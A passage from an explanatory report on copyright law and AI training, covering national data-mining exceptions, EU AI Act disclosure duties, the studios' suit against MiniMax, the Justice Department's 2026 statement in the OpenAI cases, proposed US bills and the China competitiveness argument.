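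| Singapore | Allowed for computational data analysis | No, and a contract cannot take the permission away | Lawful access required; knowingly using pirated copies is excluded |
| EU | Allowed for text and data mining | Yes, for online works by a machine-readable notice | Lawful access required |
| United Kingdom | Not covered; the exception is for non-commercial research | Yes, by declining to license | Lawful access required |

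Japan's exception is the most generous to developers, but Japanese officials said in 2024 guidance that it may not cover training meant to make a model reproduce a particular creator's expression. They also warned developers against knowingly collecting works from pirate sites. Singapore's 2021 law gives developers more certainty, because a website's terms of use cannot forbid the analysis that the law allows. However, the law restricts who can receive the copies, so a company could not simply assemble a collection there and sell it.

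The EU's opt-out gives copyright owners less control than it appears to. A newspaper can put a notice on its own website but not on every site that reposts its articles, which is why passages from the *New York Times* remained in Fan and colleagues' filtered data.

These legal systems treat shadow libraries more alike than any other source of training data. The court in *Bartz* ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library, Singapore's copyright exception excludes copies known to be pirated, and Szpunar would exclude them in the EU. Moving to another jurisdiction can therefore help a developer more with market dilution claims or licence fees than with piracy claims.

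### The EU AI Act and access to the European market

The EU's AI Act makes copyright duties a condition of selling in Europe, even for developers that train elsewhere. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of its training data. Both duties apply even to free and open-source models. The act's preamble states that they apply wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. The preamble guides judges but does not bind them as the act's articles do.

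The European Union can require any model sold there to respect European copyright opt-outs, even if it was trained elsewhere, much as it applies safety standards to imported cars. A developer could train a separate model for Europe, but frontier models are so expensive that most would presumably find it cheaper to respect the opt-outs everywhere. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

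The act therefore applies to foreign developers that nobody has sued, and requires them to disclose information without discovery. But the disclosure is limited. Under the official template, a large developer has to name the 10% of scraped web domains from which it took the most content, so a novelist still cannot check whether her book was used. The act also doesn't require developers to pay copyright owners, or entitle owners to damages when a developer ignores their opt-outs.

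### Whether US courts can reach a Chinese developer

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in Los Angeles in September 2025, testing the reach of US law. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo, produced clips of the studios' characters, and the company advertised it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

The studios must show that the court has power over MiniMax. A foreign company can come under a US court's authority by aiming its business at Americans, and a federal rule can let the judge consider the company's dealings with the whole country, not just California. Selling subscriptions to American users is good evidence of that aim, and much stronger evidence than having a website that Americans happen to find.

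Plaintiffs must also connect the infringement to the United States. US copyright law would not cover training in Shanghai, but it probably would cover clips of Darth Vader shown on American screens. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Polish broadcaster had infringed US copyright by streaming programmes from Poland to American viewers, because the programmes appeared on screens in the United States.

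Collecting damages from MiniMax could be harder than winning the case, because Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. A US judge could still forbid MiniMax to offer Hailuo to Americans, and might be able to stop American companies from knowingly helping it defy the order. MiniMax would then lose its American customers but keep its model. US copyright law can therefore make a foreign developer filter what it shows Americans, but has little power over how that developer trains its models.

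### The Justice Department's statement of interest

The US government wants its own courts not to interfere with AI training. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement in the OpenAI cases. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says this appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the training suits. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) contains the full text of the statement.

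The department mainly argues that a judge must examine each use of a work separately. Training copies an article so that a model can learn patterns of language, and no reader sees that copy. If ChatGPT later reproduces the article, that is another use, which a court can judge on its own. The department therefore considers training transformative even when the finished model sometimes reproduces its sources. It adds that a "tiny sliver" of such answers could not justify an order to stop training.

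The department attacks market dilution on the same ground. It argues that training alone gives the public nothing to read in place of the original, and that an answer that shares only a genre with a protected work takes nothing that copyright protects. It calls Judge Chhabria's contrary reasoning "deeply flawed" and gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department says that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she published. Like Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, the example leaves out the scale at which a model can write.

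Sag agrees with most of the filing but thinks it separates training from outputs too sharply. Suppose someone trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels, and it reliably writes stories that closely copy their characters and plots. Ignoring those stories when judging why the developer copied the books would be artificial. Sag would analyse the two uses separately but let how a developer handles outputs influence the ruling on training.

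The rest of the filing concerns national policy. Besides warning about concentration, the department says that the military and intelligence services need advanced AI, and that licence fees would put American companies at a disadvantage to rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright.

IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* points out that the Justice Department takes no position in its filing on how developers acquire and store their data. Anthropic's settlement was over that issue, so a court could accept everything in the filing and still hold a developer liable for a pirated library.

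#### How much weight it carries

Federal law lets the Justice Department file such a statement in any pending case without the judge's permission. The statement is not binding, and as Sag says, Judge Stein is free to ignore it. The department rejects the Copyright Office's view of dilution by citing *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The same decision gives Stein no reason to defer to the department, which does not administer the Copyright Act.

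Ross's appeal in the Third Circuit was an early test of the statement's influence. Ross told the court about the statement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and lost later that month. Ross's tool was not a language model, so the court did not reject the department's position outright. But it found market harm from training on headnotes that the tool never showed to anyone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a copy the public never sees cannot harm the market.

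### The Copyright Office's different answer

In May 2025 the Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had given a much more cautious answer. Lowenstein Sandler explains that in its draft report the Office considered training likely to be fair use when it is for non-commercial research and the model cannot reproduce the works. The Office thought fair use unlikely when a company copies expressive works from pirate sites so that its model can produce competing material, and could reasonably have bought a licence. Between these cases, the answer depends on where the data came from, what the model is for, what safeguards it has and whether licences are available.

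The Justice Department's rule is simpler for developers to follow because they would know that training is lawful before they start. The Office's approach fits the statute's case-by-case test better, but developers could apply it confidently only in extreme cases.

Shortly after the draft appeared, the Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who sued to keep her post. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that lets her stay while the case continues. She could therefore still publish a final version that contradicts the Justice Department, though judges would not have to follow it either.

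### What Congress could change

Unlike either agency, Congress can change the law. It could declare all training lawful, require a licence or force developers to disclose their data. A new law could not reopen final judgments, so Anthropic's settlement would stand.

The White House has asked for none of those three. Besides voluntary licensing, its framework of March 2026 proposes federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, and further monitoring of the case law. The administration also asked Congress to leave the question of training to the courts, and five months later it told a court how to answer that question.

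Some members of Congress want to go much further, mostly in the owners' favour:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in July 2025 that people could sue a company that trains on their copyrighted work or personal data without express consent.
- Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let an owner who suspects copying demand a developer's training records through a subpoena. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work.
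- A 2024 bill by Adam Schiff, then a member of the House, would have required developers to tell the Copyright Office which protected works they had used before releasing a model.

Of these, the TRAIN Act would do most to improve lawsuits as a way to regulate training, because copyright owners could learn what a developer copied without first spending years in discovery. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would settle whether developers need permission, but they would still have to find millions of owners. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

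### The argument about China

The Justice Department's warning about foreign rivals is mainly about China. The argument is that if American companies must pay for data that Chinese companies take for free, the Chinese companies will train better models for less money, and the United States will lose markets and military strength. DeepSeek's use of Anna's Archive makes it seem that Chinese companies do behave differently from American ones.

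The size of the disadvantage is much less clear. The department does not estimate it and, in a footnote, takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible. If effective computing grows fourfold a year and a developer spends a tenth of its computing budget on licences, it falls about four weeks behind where it would have been. That delay would matter in a very close race but would not erase a lead of several months. A complete ban on training with copyrighted text would set a developer back much further, though courts are more likely to award money.

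Chinese developers are also held back more by a shortage of advanced chips than by the price of books. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the embargo on advanced chips was. China also places some legal limits on copying. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to use lawful data sources and respect intellectual property. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held a company liable because its image service reproduced the Japanese superhero Ultraman. But the court awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, so Chinese law is a weaker deterrent than American statutory damages.

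The China argument is therefore strongest against rules that no developer could follow and damages large enough to bankrupt one, but weak against a modest royalty. It also leaves open who should pay. If the country needs cheap training data for its defence, taxpayers could compensate the authors, as they pay for other things the military needs.

#### Shifting the bill to the government

A statute for doing roughly that already exists. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, if a company infringes copyright while working for the government and with its authorisation or consent, the copyright owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner can recover "reasonable and entire compensation", which can include the minimum statutory damages, but cannot get an injunction or the higher awards for wilful infringement. Congress first made such a rule for patents,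 broadened it during the First World War so that lawsuits would not hold up military suppliers, and added copyright in 1960.

The president could use this law without a vote in Congress, for example by ordering a model for the intelligence services and authorising the developer to copy the works it needs. The copyright owners could not stop the training, but the Treasury would owe them up to $8.1 billion for the news publishers' works alone, at the usual minimum award.

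In a footnote to its September filing, the Justice Department said it does not contend that the government authorised any of the copying in the OpenAI cases or that the copying was for the government's benefit. OpenAI therefore remains responsible for any damages itself. Even if a future administration used Section 1498 freely, it would give developers limited help, because it covers work done for the government and not chatbots that companies build to sell to the public.
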